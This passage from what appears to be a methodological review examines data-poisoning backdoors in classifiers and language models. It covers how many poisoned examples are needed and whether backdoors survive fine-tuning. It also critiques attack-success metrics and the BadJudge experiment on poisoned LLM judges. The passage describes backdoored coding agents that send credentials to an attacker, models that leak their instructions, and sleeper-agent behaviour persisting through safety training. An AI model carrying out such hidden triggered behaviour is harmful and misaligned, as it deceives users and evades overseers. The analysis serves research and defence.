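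Producing gibberish, as the models in the study learned to do, is much simpler than, say, leaking a user's data, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a complex behaviour to a frontier model. The largest model in the study was also much smaller than frontier models. The backdoors may not last, either. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and in the researchers' tests, backdoors from pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning.

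### What later experiments add

*SilentCall* (2026) repeated the comparison for a more complex behaviour, hidden tool calls by an AI agent. It fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181. A run counted as a success if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoning rate.

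This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the poisoning rate, although the amount of benign data varied only fourfold. It also shows that the number needed is not always 250. It evidently depends on the behaviour, the model and the kind of training, and nobody has a formula that predicts it for a new case.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives another reason for caution about complex behaviours. It poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, several hundred times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model, and tested models of up to 4 billion parameters after each phase of training. On one of several test sets, the better of two poisoning designs had an average success rate in the largest model of only 1.1% after pretraining, but 16.2% after the first round of fine-tuning. Later training can therefore make a backdoor more active as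 well as weaken it, and a test straight after pretraining may miss it.

Besides diluting the poisoned data, clean data can help create the backdoor. In *SilentCall*, benign examples kept the behaviour tied to the trigger, and when there were too few, the model misbehaved even when the trigger was absent. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a set of poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor on its own created a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. This happened in both language models and an image classifier.

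The spam filter shows how this can happen. If the company trained only on the 100 poisoned emails, a filter that called every email legitimate would have zero loss without using t. The clean data include ordinary spam labeled "spam", so that filter would no longer have zero loss. The remaining difference between the poisoned emails and the ordinary spam is t, so the filter learns to use t. Clarke and colleagues give a similar explanation based on a toy model, in which the clean examples resolve an ambiguity in the poisoned ones. They conclude that checking training examples one at a time can underestimate what a model will learn from the whole dataset.

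### Where the rate still matters

The number of poisoned examples may largely determine whether a backdoor forms, but the poisoning rate affects how well the model works on clean inputs. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures the relative increase in a language model's perplexity on clean text when part of its pretraining data is corrupted. This increase approximately follows a power law in the poisoning rate, so each doubling of the rate multiplies the increase by roughly the same factor.

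Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analyse both effects together. In their model, each training example is poisoned with probability ρ, so the learner receives data from a mixture of (1 − ρ) clean and ρ poisoned, as in pooled training. They count an attack as successful only if the poisoned model does about as well as a clean model would on both clean and triggered inputs. Their definition of success therefore includes performance on clean inputs, which Manoj and Blum have to add separately.

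They identify three factors that jointly determine the outcome: the poisoning rate, the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. The role of the rate is visible in their upper bounds. Let R be the model's risk on the mixture, meaning roughly how far its predictions are from the best possible ones. Then

$$\text{risk on clean inputs} \;\leq\; \frac{R}{1-\rho}+\dots \qquad\qquad \text{risk on triggered inputs} \;\leq\; \frac{R}{\rho}+\dots$$

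where the dots stand for a term that depends on the trigger and the clean data as well as on ρ. The reason for the first terms is simple. R is a weighted average over clean and triggered inputs, and a group with a small weight can have a high risk without raising the average much. If R is 0.001 and ρ is 1%, the first term limits the risk on clean inputs to about 0.001, but the risk on triggered inputs only to 0.1. Wang, Xian and colleagues accordingly conclude that a high rate can harm performance on clean data and a low rate can make the backdoor unreliable.

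This can be consistent with the finding that the rate hardly matters, because R also changes with the size of the dataset. If R falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the total number of training examples, then R/ρ is proportional to 1/(nρ). Since nρ is the expected number of poisoned examples, the first term of the bound then depends only on that number. If R falls more slowly, as Wang, Xian and colleagues say it often does for methods such as k-nearest neighbours (which classifies an input by the labels of the most similar training examples), the term grows when clean data are added and the number of poisoned examples stays fixed. The attack may still succeed when the bound grows, but this argument no longer guarantees it.

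Wang, Xian and colleagues leave open the question of when an attack can succeed as the poisoning rate approaches zero. They conjecture that the answer depends on the distribution of the clean data and on the learning algorithm.

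## Activation: deployment and the arrival of the trigger

The activation stage contains two events. First, the victim deploys the model, which makes the backdoor reachable. Later, an input containing the trigger activates the backdoor, which does no harm until then. Tong and colleagues put both under one heading, but the events have different causes and can be far apart in time. The company might install its spam filter once, in March. The first spam containing t might arrive in June, with thousands more after it, or might never arrive.

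### What has to hold for the backdoor to act

A triggered email gets the target label in service only if

$$f\big(p(A(x,t));\,\Theta_{d}\big) = k$$

Here Θ_d stands for the parameters that the company deploys, and p for any processing of an input before it reaches the model. The standard definition instead uses Θ̃, the parameters that came out of training, and unprocessed inputs. An attack success rate measured in the laboratory therefore applies to the deployed system only if the backdoor still works after the company's changes to the model and the input.

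Suppose the filter reads only the first 500 words of each email and the trigger is an extra last line. In a longer email, p removes the trigger and the backdoor does nothing. Image systems often resize or compress pictures, which may blur a small pattern. Abad and colleagues assume, without testing it, that the model still gives the target label after most small changes to a triggered image, because any backdoor meant for realistic use would need this property. The assumption is limited to "most" changes because the trigger is often a small change itself, so removing it is also a small change, and doing so restores the correct label.

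Gu and colleagues tested a physical trigger by sticking a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographing it. Their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a trigger can still work when photographed, but one photograph is not enough to estimate how often.

The output must also have an effect. If the company runs the new filter on trial, logging its labels while an older filter decides what to deliver, the new filter can label triggered spam "legitimate" without letting any through. Published success rates usually measure only the model's output. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands. Their backdoor makes the agent issue a command that sends a file of credentials to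 the adversary's server. They count a success when the agent issues the command, but the command would fail on a machine with no internet access.

### Who supplies the trigger

In the spam example, the adversary sends the trigger. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of backdoor "triggered by attacker" and contrasts it with one "triggered by user", where an ordinary person includes the trigger without knowing what it does.

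In their account, an attacker-triggered backdoor mainly harms the company that provides the model, by damaging its reputation or making its agents take harmful actions. A user-triggered backdoor harms users. Their example is a model that makes hostile statements about a politician whenever a question contains the politician's name. People who ask get manipulated answers, and the politician's reputation may suffer too.

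An adversary needs fewer capabilities when users trigger the backdoor. The users supply the inputs, so the adversary doesn't have to do anything after the model is deployed, although the NIST taxonomy lists control of test inputs as a requirement for backdoor attacks. Relying on users also complicates the rule that a trigger must be rare. The politician's name has to be uncommon in the inputs the victim uses to evaluate the model, yet common in the inputs of the people the adversary wants to reach.

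Wang, Zhang and colleagues also consider a provider that deploys a backdoored model on purpose. The provider is then the adversary, so no one matches the definition's unknowing victim who trains and deploys the model, and only the users are deceived.

The sender of the trigger and the person harmed can vary separately, although the two categories tie them together. With the spam filter, or with a trigger that gets past a model's refusals, the adversary or an ally sends the trigger, but the people harmed may be the filter's users or members of the public.

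In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor that honest users can activate by accident. They fine-tuned four language models to summarise documents, after altering 2% of the training examples that asked for a brief summary. The trigger made the models' summaries 6.2 to 7.3 times as long as their usual brief ones for legal cases, and 1.6 to 2.3 times as long for news articles. In models trained on clean data, the trigger phrases changed the length by less than 7%. The summaries remained accurate, so users would have little reason to suspect an attack, but they would pay for the extra text. In a second version, the trigger was an ordinary way of asking for a short summary, which anyone might type.

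The trigger can also arrive in material that the model reads while working. In Zhan and colleagues' threat model, the adversary puts it in a file in a code repository, and the agent reads it while fixing an unrelated fault. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) allows the trigger to appear in the user's request, the system's background instructions or the agent's surroundings. Its triggers include place names, a range of network addresses and the language of the request. Triggers like these could activate a backdoor without anyone deliberately sending them. Another model can also supply the trigger. In *BadJudge*, one backdoored model writes it into its answers and a second one reads them.

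### Changes to the model before deployment

Victims often change a model between training and use. If the company retrains its filter from scratch every month, it discards the old parameters and their backdoor, but each retraining can create the backdoor again if the 100 poisoned emails are still in the dataset. If the company instead fine-tunes the existing filter on new mail, it starts from Θ̃, and the backdoor may survive.

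*BadNets* contains an early test of this. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored American traffic-sign classifier, kept the early layers, which detect shapes and other visual features, and retrained the final layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A network derived from an American classifier without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the trigger alone accounts for only a small part of the backdoored network's drop.

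The 25% fall reported in the paper's abstract comes from a network whose backdoor Gu and colleagues strengthened before retraining. That network scored 45.1% on triggered signs, about 25 percentage points below the honest network on the same signs. Its accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

Strictly speaking, the new network no longer has the original backdoor. Its labels are different, so the old target label k may not exist and ε₁ can't be calculated. But the network can still detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues found that the neurons that responded only to the trigger in the American network also responded to it in the Swedish one, which was enough to disrupt the new final layers.

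Merging models is another common change. Tong and colleagues averaged the weights of two backdoored judges, one that scores single answers and one that picks the better of two. When the adversary had the most access, merging cut the attack success rate to near zero for scoring single answers, but only from 95.0% to 58.8% for picking the better of two.

### Whether later training removes the backdoor

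Clean fine-tuning doesn't directly train a model to drop a backdoor. If none of the new examples contains the trigger, the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to triggered inputs. The backdoor weakens only as a side effect of fitting the weights to the new examples.

The best-known study of backdoor persistence in language models is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). According to Huang and colleagues, some hidden behaviours persisted through supervised fine-tuning (training on model answers), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Zhan and colleagues add that one model inserted slightly more security flaws into code after reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be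 noise or a result of improved ability.

Zhan and colleagues tracked the credential-stealing backdoor through both kinds of training in three coding models. After inserting the backdoor, they acted as a developer unaware of it, fine-tuning each model on successful, harmless coding sessions and then using reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing software bugs. They tested each model on 100 triggered inputs after each stage.

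| Model size (parameters) | Attack success before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, and reinforcement learning left the remainder almost unchanged. But when the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the 30-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, a difference of six inputs out of 100. Zhan and colleagues don't know whether this would recur. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) argues that such increases can happen.

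A low success rate can still be dangerous if the adversary can try repeatedly. The 7-billion-parameter model issued the command on 2% of inputs with an early trigger. If each attempt were independent, 35 attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success:

$$1 - 0.98^{35} \approx 0.51$$

Other models kept more of the backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) trained a language model to reveal its confidential instructions when triggered, then fine-tuned it to sort news articles by topic. The attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean model, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

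How long a backdoor lasts also seems hard to predict from its initial strength. Souly and colleagues took three versions of their language-switching backdoor, all with a success rate near 100%, and continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The three weakened at different rates. One version's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. The versions differed in how the poisoned examples had been spread through training, but Souly and colleagues consider three cases too few to explain the pattern. They also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive all the later training that turns a language model into a commercial assistant.

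### Deliberate removal

Huang and colleagues studied a defender who suspects a backdoor but does not know its trigger. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger and trains the model to ignore it, hoping the unknown one will disappear as well.

In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model that can use software tools, installing a second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of cases. The original survived intact in about 15% and partly in 10%. In the remaining 19% or so, the original trigger still worked but produced the second backdoor's behaviour. For example, a trigger that had made the agent transfer money might now make it delete a file.

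Training away the known backdoor then removed nearly all the remaining original backdoors. In one version of this step, the model learned to carry on with the user's task, and the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In another, the model learned to acknowledge the known trigger and refuse the harmful action, and the original's success rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. Some models in the second version still recognised the known trigger every time but no longer acted on it. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in one repaired model's internal activity.

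These results are more encouraging than those for ordinary fine-tuning, but backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. When two to four were installed together, adding another erased only about 36% of them. If the defender knew one of the original triggers, training away its backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others tested.

### The chosen trigger and other activating inputs

The definition singles out one trigger, t, because the adversary chose it. The finished model may respond to much more. Define the activation set as all the inputs that get the target label from the backdoored model but not from an honestly trained one:

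$$S = \{x : f(x;\tilde{\Theta}) = k \ \text{ and } \ f(x;\Theta) \neq k\}$$

A successful attack puts most triggered inputs in S, but the definition doesn't exclude other inputs. S may also contain ordinary mistakes unrelated to the poisoning, since even two unpoisoned training runs rarely produce identical models.

Results differ on how readily inputs other than t activate a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' tests, phrases that resembled the trigger mostly failed to activate it. But when Li, Yang and colleagues used an ordinary-language trigger, several of its synonyms also produced overlong summaries. Clean models lengthened their summaries for these synonyms too, but by much less. *Patronus* (2025) searched backdoored language models for their triggers and found some that the attacker had not intended, possibly because the models had been trained on combinations of several triggers.

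Unintended triggers make defence harder. A company that discovers t can block every email containing it, but other inputs in S will still get through.

### Alternative triggers

Abad and colleagues argue that neutralising the known trigger may leave most of the backdoor in place. They split an image classifier into two parts. The first turns an image into a list of features, and the second uses those features to choose a label. For the smallest images in their experiments, the first part reduces 3,072 colour values to 512 features.

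After poisoned training, the first part shifts the features in a particular direction when the trigger is present, and the second part treats a large shift in that direction as evidence for k. Because the first part compresses many possible images into fewer features, other changes to the image, which Abad and colleagues call alternative triggers, can produce a similar shift. They state in their abstract that they prove such triggers must exist, but their argument depends on assumptions about how the features behave, such as that most triggered images shift in roughly the same direction.

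An experiment tested part of this by directly changing the features of 100 clean images, moving them gradually in the direction associated with the trigger. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full shift, and was close to 100% at the full shift. The measured direction therefore does control the output.

The researchers then searched for alternative triggers in models backdoored by four published attacks, before and after attempted repairs. One repair method, BAN, fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons. Another, NAD, fine-tunes it to resemble a clean model internally. The results below are for a ten-class image dataset, where random guessing would pick the target label about 10% of the time.

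| Attack that created the backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A defender who tested only the original trigger would conclude that both methods had worked in nearly every case. But the alternative triggers still succeeded 63% to 87% of the time, below the "> 90%" that the paper's introduction gives for repaired models.

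Abad and colleagues also gave the defender the original trigger and retrained the model on triggered images with their correct labels. This reduced the original trigger's success to about chance for three of the four attacks, but alternative triggers often still worked. The earlier example of a spam filter that passes any email with an odd feature shows why. Retraining on spam that contains t might teach the filter that t is not odd. The filter would then block emails containing t, but spam with another odd phrase could still get through because the filter still associates oddness with legitimate email.

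These alternative triggers could just be adversarial examples. Abad and colleagues search for a separate change for each image, whereas a normal trigger can be added to any new input. Clean classifiers are also vulnerable to changes found by searching image by image. The paper reports that the *original* triggers have no effect on clean models, but it gives no results for the same search on clean models. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 63% to 87% is due to the poisoning.

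Abad and colleagues answer that their search favours changes that shift the features in the backdoor's direction. But in many of their tests, an ordinary adversarial search that ignores this direction achieved similar success and similar alignment with the direction. They take this as evidence that the backdoor occupies a large region of the feature space. It could also mean that the direction partly reflects the features the model normally uses to recognise the target class. At one point they define the backdoor region as *all* features that lead to the target label. By that definition, every successful adversarial example aimed at k would count as an alternative trigger.

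They say the strongest evidence would be a single alternative trigger that works on many images, but they leave finding one to future work. Such a trigger would also matter more in practice, because finding a new change for each image takes detailed access to the repaired model, which an adversary who only poisoned the training data may not have.

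## Measuring success, with one published experiment in full

Researchers judge a backdoor by how often triggered inputs produce the target output and how normally the model behaves on all other inputs. Tong and colleagues define the first measure as ε₁, the attack success rate (ASR), and the second as ε₂, clean accuracy, which is how often the poisoned model agrees with a clean one.

Either rate is easy to achieve alone. A filter that passes every email has an ASR of 100%, and a filter with no backdoor behaves normally. Similarly, a defence that made the spam filter block all email, including legitimate messages, would cut the ASR to zero. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 defences and found that an ASR was reported for about 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but clean accuracy was reported for only about 48% and 39%, respectively.

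### What clean accuracy compares

Most papers measure clean accuracy against the true labels rather than against a clean model. For example, Abbasi and colleagues define it as the probability that f(x) = y on a benign test set.

Suppose a clean filter and a backdoored filter each classify 980 of 1,000 everyday emails correctly, so both have 98% accuracy against the true labels. If they make the same 20 mistakes, ε₂ is 100%. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 40 emails and ε₂ is 96%. High agreement, however, does guarantee similar accuracy. If two filters disagree on 1% of emails, their accuracy can differ by at most one percentage point.

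Agreement is therefore the stricter measure, but it penalizes the backdoored filter even for correctly classifying an email that the clean one got wrong. Two clean filters also disagree on some emails, so an ε₂ of 96% might be ordinary. A researcher can check this by training a second clean filter and comparing it with the first. The victim can't calculate ε₂ because it has no clean copy of its model, but it can measure accuracy on labelled emails.

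*DeBackdoor* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, conflates matching a clean model's output with giving the correct label. It requires the backdoored model to give the same result as "an equivalent clean model" but writes the condition as f(x) = y, which means the same thing only if the clean model never makes a mistake.

Language-model papers have added further meanings:

| What the model's clean output has to match | Where |
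|---|---|
| the true label | Abbasi and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| a clean model's output | Tong and colleagues, in their definition |
| a different model's output | Tong and colleagues, in their experiment |
| nothing in particular, as long as the hidden behaviour is absent | Souly and colleagues |

In their language-switching tests, Souly and colleagues define clean accuracy as the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model doesn't switch to German, so a model that answered every prompt with English nonsense would score 100%. They also ran their fine-tuned models on standard benchmarks, which would catch that kind of damage, and found little difference from models trained without the poison.

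### Which triggered inputs to count

Suppose a researcher trains one spam filter on the poisoned collection and another on clean emails only, then runs four tests of 500 emails each:

| Filter | Test emails | Number passed as "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | spam with t | 450 |
| Backdoored | legitimate mail with t | 490 |
| Clean | spam with t | 25 |
| Backdoored | spam with a different odd phrase | 30 |

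On the spam with t, the ASR is 450/500, or 90%. If the researcher adds the 500 legitimate emails to the same test, 490 of them pass and the ASR rises to 940/1,000, or 94%. The backdoor is no stronger, because those 490 emails were supposed to pass and nearly all of them would have passed through a clean filter too.

This is possible because the formula for ε₁ places no condition on the true label of a triggered input. *BITE* (2022), a study of backdoors in text classifiers, avoids this by counting only test inputs whose true label is not the target. Manoj and Blum's formal goal for the adversary has the same restriction. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists label flip rate, which for a two-label task is the share of inputs with one true label that the model assigns to the other. In the spam example, the label flip rate stays at 90% however much legitimate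 mail the researcher adds.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, study backdoors meant to make a model classify images of one class as another, such as trucks as deer. They narrow the count further by measuring success only on the 1,000 test images of the source class, so a triggered ship classified as a deer doesn't count.

With more labels, including the target class inflates the ASR less, but the effect is still visible. Abad, Franch and colleagues tested clean classifiers on images with their triggers added. The classifiers chose the target label about 10% of the time on a ten-class dataset, 1% on a 100-class dataset and 0.5% on a 200-class one, probably because the test included images of the target class, which the classifiers labelled correctly. The researchers describe these rates as close to random chance, but a good classifier doesn't guess at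 random. Without the target-class images, the rates should be much lower.

### What a clean model does with the trigger

The clean filter in the table lets through 25 of the 500 spam emails with t. It has no backdoor, so these are either ordinary mistakes or mistakes that such an unusual phrase would cause in any filter. Not all 450 successes can therefore be attributed to the backdoor.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, propose subtracting the clean model's rate:

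$$\text{ASRD} = \big|\,\text{ASR}(\text{poisoned model}) - \text{ASR}(\text{clean model})\,\big|$$

For the spam filter, this "attack success rate difference" is a net change of 90 − 5 = 85 percentage points. If the backdoored filter also passes the 25 emails that the clean one passed, the poisoning changed the outcome for 425 emails. If it blocks all 25, the poisoning turned 450 blocked emails into passed ones and 25 passed emails into blocked ones. Comparing the two filters email by email would show which outcomes changed.

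Subtracting the clean model's rate can change an attack's measured success a little or a lot. For a trigger made of inserted words, Shen and colleagues found that a clean language model gave the target label to 8.92% of film reviews containing the trigger and a poisoned model to 100%, a difference of about 91 points. They then tested triggers that rewrite the whole text in another style, such as poetry. On a hate-speech dataset, one clean model gave the target label to 88.55% of the rewritten texts and the poisoned version to 90.04%, so the backdoor accounted for only about 1.5 points of the attack's reported 90% success rate.

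They offer two explanations. Rewriting can produce text so unlike the training data that any model makes mistakes on it, and it can change the meaning. If rewriting turns a negative review into a positive one, a model that labels it "positive" is correct. In Manoj and Blum's terms, that trigger is not consistent with the true labels.

The baseline also depends on the labels involved, even when the trigger stays the same. Dey and Islam trained a classifier on clean labels and measured what they call the clean-label floor. It was 0.1% for trucks classified as deer and 6.1% for dogs classified as cats, which classifiers often confuse anyway. If a defence reduced the ASR to 6% in both cases, it would have removed the whole effect for dogs, but the floor would explain almost none of the remaining 6% for trucks.

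The absolute value in the formula for ASRD can mislead readers. If poisoning makes a model *less* likely to give the target label, the attack has backfired, but ASRD is still positive. This happens in the *BadJudge* results.

### The wrong-key test

The last row of the table shows whether the filter has learned t or something broader. The filter passes 30 of 500 spam emails that contain a different odd phrase, close to the 25 that the clean filter passes when the phrase is t. If it had passed 400, it would be the kind of filter described earlier, which passes emails with odd features in general.

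Chen and colleagues used this wrong-key test for face recognition. They excluded inputs that truly had the target label, and measured a rate of 0% in every experiment, whether the wrong key was another photograph, pattern or pair of glasses. They deliberately made the test hard to pass by counting any prediction of the target label for a wrong key, whatever the model's confidence, whereas an ordinary success required more than 85% confidence in that label.

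Zero is a reasonable aim for that system because it chose among 1,283 people, so a mistaken identification is rarely the person the adversary picked. A spam filter has only two labels, so every spam email it misses gets the target label. The sensible standard for a backdoored filter is therefore the clean filter's error rate on the same wrong-key emails.

Souly and colleagues use a modern counterpart called near-trigger accuracy, which measures how often the model behaves normally when given a phrase that looks similar to the trigger. In their fine-tuning experiments, the median over five runs per setting stayed high across different amounts of clean and poisoned data.

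Both tests cover only the wrong triggers that somebody thought to try. A score of 0% for twenty pairs of glasses is little evidence of whether a hat would activate the backdoor. In the searches described earlier, researchers looked for any input that would activate a backdoor, so a model can pass these tests and still fail such a search.

### The *BadJudge* experiment

*BadJudge* (Tong et al., ICLR 2025) examines the use of one language model, the judge, to grade the answers of another, the candidate. Some judges score a single answer from 1 to 5, while others choose the better of two answers. Companies and researchers use the results to decide which model is best, so an adversary who controls a judge can make its own model look better or a competitor's look worse.

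The attack involves two altered models. The adversary's candidate puts a trigger in its answers, and the judge has learned to reward that trigger.

**Generation.** The researchers, playing the adversary, poisoned 10% of the judge's training examples in the main experiments. They tried a rare word, a writing style and a sentence structure as triggers. The target label was the top score, 5. They poisoned all the candidate's training data, because the adversary owns the candidate and wants the trigger in every answer.

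Strictly speaking, the judge has a backdoor but this candidate does not. A backdoor stays hidden until a trigger appears, and the judge grades normally until it receives an answer containing the trigger. The candidate doesn't fit this definition because it produces the trigger whatever the input.

The three levels of access apply to the judge's training data:

| Access | Example | Chooses the text | Chooses the score | Chooses which examples |
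|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | someone who posts text on websites | yes | no | no |
| Partial | a dishonest annotator | yes | yes | no |
| Full | someone who supplies the finished weights | yes | yes | yes |

**Insertion.** The main judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct (about 7 billion parameters), fine-tuned on 100,000 graded answers. All three levels of access used the same kind of training, so full access here means a freer choice of poisoned examples. The experiment doesn't test an adversary who edits weights directly, which someone supplying finished weights could do.

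**Activation.** The candidate answered 80 prompts from MT-Bench, a public set of test questions, and the judge scored the answers. The researchers checked by hand that the trigger was always present. They defined the ASR as the share of answers that received a 5.

With the rare-word trigger, the ASR was 1.25% under minimal access, 25.0% under partial access and 93.8% under full access. A clean judge had given none of these answers a 5, the top score. Under full access, the average score rose from 1.51 to 4.9, although the answers were poor. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used for comparison, gave them an average of 1.61. Two other judge models of similar size had ASRs of 90.0% and 78.75% under full access.

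The ASR counts only top scores. In the minimal-access result, only one answer in 80 received a 5, but the average score rose from 1.31 to 2.33 with the rare word as the trigger. That rise of about one point on a five-point scale is the 20% inflation mentioned earlier. With the other two triggers, the average score fell slightly.

### Does severity rise with access?

Tong and colleagues conclude that the ASR "gradually scales with the assumptions", meaning that it rises as the adversary gets more access. Each cell below gives the ASR before and after the judge was poisoned. For pairwise judges, success means that the judge preferred the adversary's answer to one from the model Gemma.

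| Judge's task | Trigger | Minimal access | Partial access | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | rare word | 0.0% → 1.25% | 0.0% → 25.0% | 0.0% → 93.8% |
| Single scores | writing style | 0.0% → 0.0% | 13.8% → 85.0% | 5.0% → 62.5% |
| Single scores | sentence structure | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 10.0% | 5.0% → 87.5% |
| Pairwise | rare word | 18.8% → 31.2% | 27.5% → 25.0% | 22.5% → 95.0% |
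| Pairwise | writing style | 26.2% → 7.5% | 23.8% → 7.5% | 21.2% → 10.0% |
| Pairwise | sentence structure | 21.2% → 7.5% | 18.8% → 6.25% | 21.2% → 6.25% |

For single scores, the claim holds for two of the three triggers. It fails for the style trigger, which reaches 85.0% under partial access but only 62.5% under full access. It still fails after subtracting the rates before poisoning, which leaves gains of 71.2 and 57.5 points.

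The pairwise results, most of which appear only in the appendix, support the claim less well. The rare word did slightly worse under partial access than under minimal access. The other two triggers failed at every level of access, with the poisoned judge choosing the adversary's answers *less* often than the clean judge had. By Shen and colleagues' formula, the style trigger under minimal access would still have an attack strength of 18.7 points, even though the attack hurt the adversary's chances.

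Full access made the rare word far more effective in both tasks, and minimal access achieved little with any trigger. But the results don't show that each extra power reliably adds to the damage.

### Rates before poisoning

A clean judge sometimes gives a 5 because an answer deserves it. Tong and colleagues note that the five scores are equally common in the judge's training data, so some 5s would be expected without any attack. They therefore report the rates of 5s before and after the attack.

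The baseline matters most in a second version of the experiment, where the adversary wants a competitor's model to get the lowest score. Here the competitor has unknowingly adopted a model that puts the trigger in its answers. With the rare word and full access, the ASR was 96.2%, higher than the 93.8% for promoting the adversary's own model. But the clean judge had already given the lowest score to 68.8% of the competitor's answers, so poisoning added only about 27 points, compared with 94 for promoting the adversary's own model. Full access added no more than partial access for any of the three triggers, though rates above 95% leave little room for improvement.

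Two smaller case studies show the same contrast. Tong and colleagues poisoned a guardrail model, which labels prompts as safe or unsafe, and the share of unsafe prompts it labeled safe rose from 45.03% to 82.87%. The abstract gives the higher figure as 89%. They also poisoned a model that ranks search results. It put the poisoned document first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries, up from 0.687%, so the backdoor accounts for almost all of that rate.

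The meaning of "before" in the main experiment isn't entirely clear. The caption of the results table defines it as neither model being poisoned, but according to the text, the ASR always uses answers from the poisoned candidate and only the judge changes. The text's version would be the right baseline, equivalent to giving a clean spam filter the emails with t.

### Eighty prompts

With 80 answers, the ASR can only change in steps of 1.25 percentage points. Sampling error is a bigger limitation. A standard 95% interval for the 93.8% result (75 successes out of 80) runs from about 86% to 97%, and for 20 out of 80 it runs from about 17% to 36%. The three rare-word results for single scores differ by more than sampling error would explain.

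Results also vary between training runs. Tong and colleagues state that they averaged the main results over three random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. Many of those averages should then fall between multiples of 1.25, but every ASR in the main table is a multiple of 1.25 after rounding, so the figures look like results from single runs.

The rates before poisoning give a rough idea of the noise. The access level concerns the judge's training data, so it should not affect a clean judge. But a clean judge gave a 5 to 0.0%, 13.8% and 5.0% of the answers with the style trigger in the minimal, partial and full access rows. If these are repeated measurements of the same thing, they differ by up to 14 points. The drop from 85.0% with partial access to 62.5% with full access is larger than that, but one run of each is weak evidence that partial access is more dangerous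 for this trigger.

The figures for a lower poisoning rate also disagree. For single scores with 1% of the training data poisoned, the ASR is 81.2% in the text and 76.3% in the appendix table that is supposed to contain the full results. The difference is four answers out of 80, and either figure would mean a serious attack. The discrepancies matter more for two related claims. According to the abstract, the adversary's score triples at this rate, which matches the rise from 1.4 to 4.6 in the text, but in the appendix table the score rises from 2.03 to 4.54, a little more than double. The text also describes a marginal drop in clean accuracy of about 5%, but in the table clean accuracy falls by half, from 45.0% to 22.5%.

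One per cent of this dataset is about 1,000 examples, so even the smallest number of poisoned examples in the comparison is large relative to the poison counts described earlier.

### Clean accuracy in the experiment

Tong and colleagues measured how often the judge gave a clean answer exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini did, rather than using ε₂. The clean judge matched GPT-4o-mini's score on 34 of 80 answers, or 42.5%.

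Agreement with GPT-4o-mini can rise, unlike agreement with a clean judge, which starts at 100% and can only fall. It rose to 55.0% under minimal access with the rare word, but fell by about 5.5 points on average across the 18 results in the main table. The text gives an average of 2.56, perhaps for a different set of runs.

We can infer little about ε₂ from the published figures. In the strongest rare-word attack on single scores, agreement with GPT-4o-mini went from 34 answers to 36. The poisoned and clean judges might have given the same score to as many as 78 of the 80 answers, or to none, if the 36 matches were all on different answers from the original 34. A large fall in matches puts a tighter limit on ε₂. With the style trigger and partial access, matches fell from 34 to 19, so the judge must have changed at least 15 of its scores on clean answers, and ε₂ can't have been above about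 81%.

### Merging two judges

The defence that Tong and colleagues recommend is the merging described earlier, an equal average of the weights of two backdoored judges fine-tuned from the same base model:

$$\theta_{merged} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_B$$

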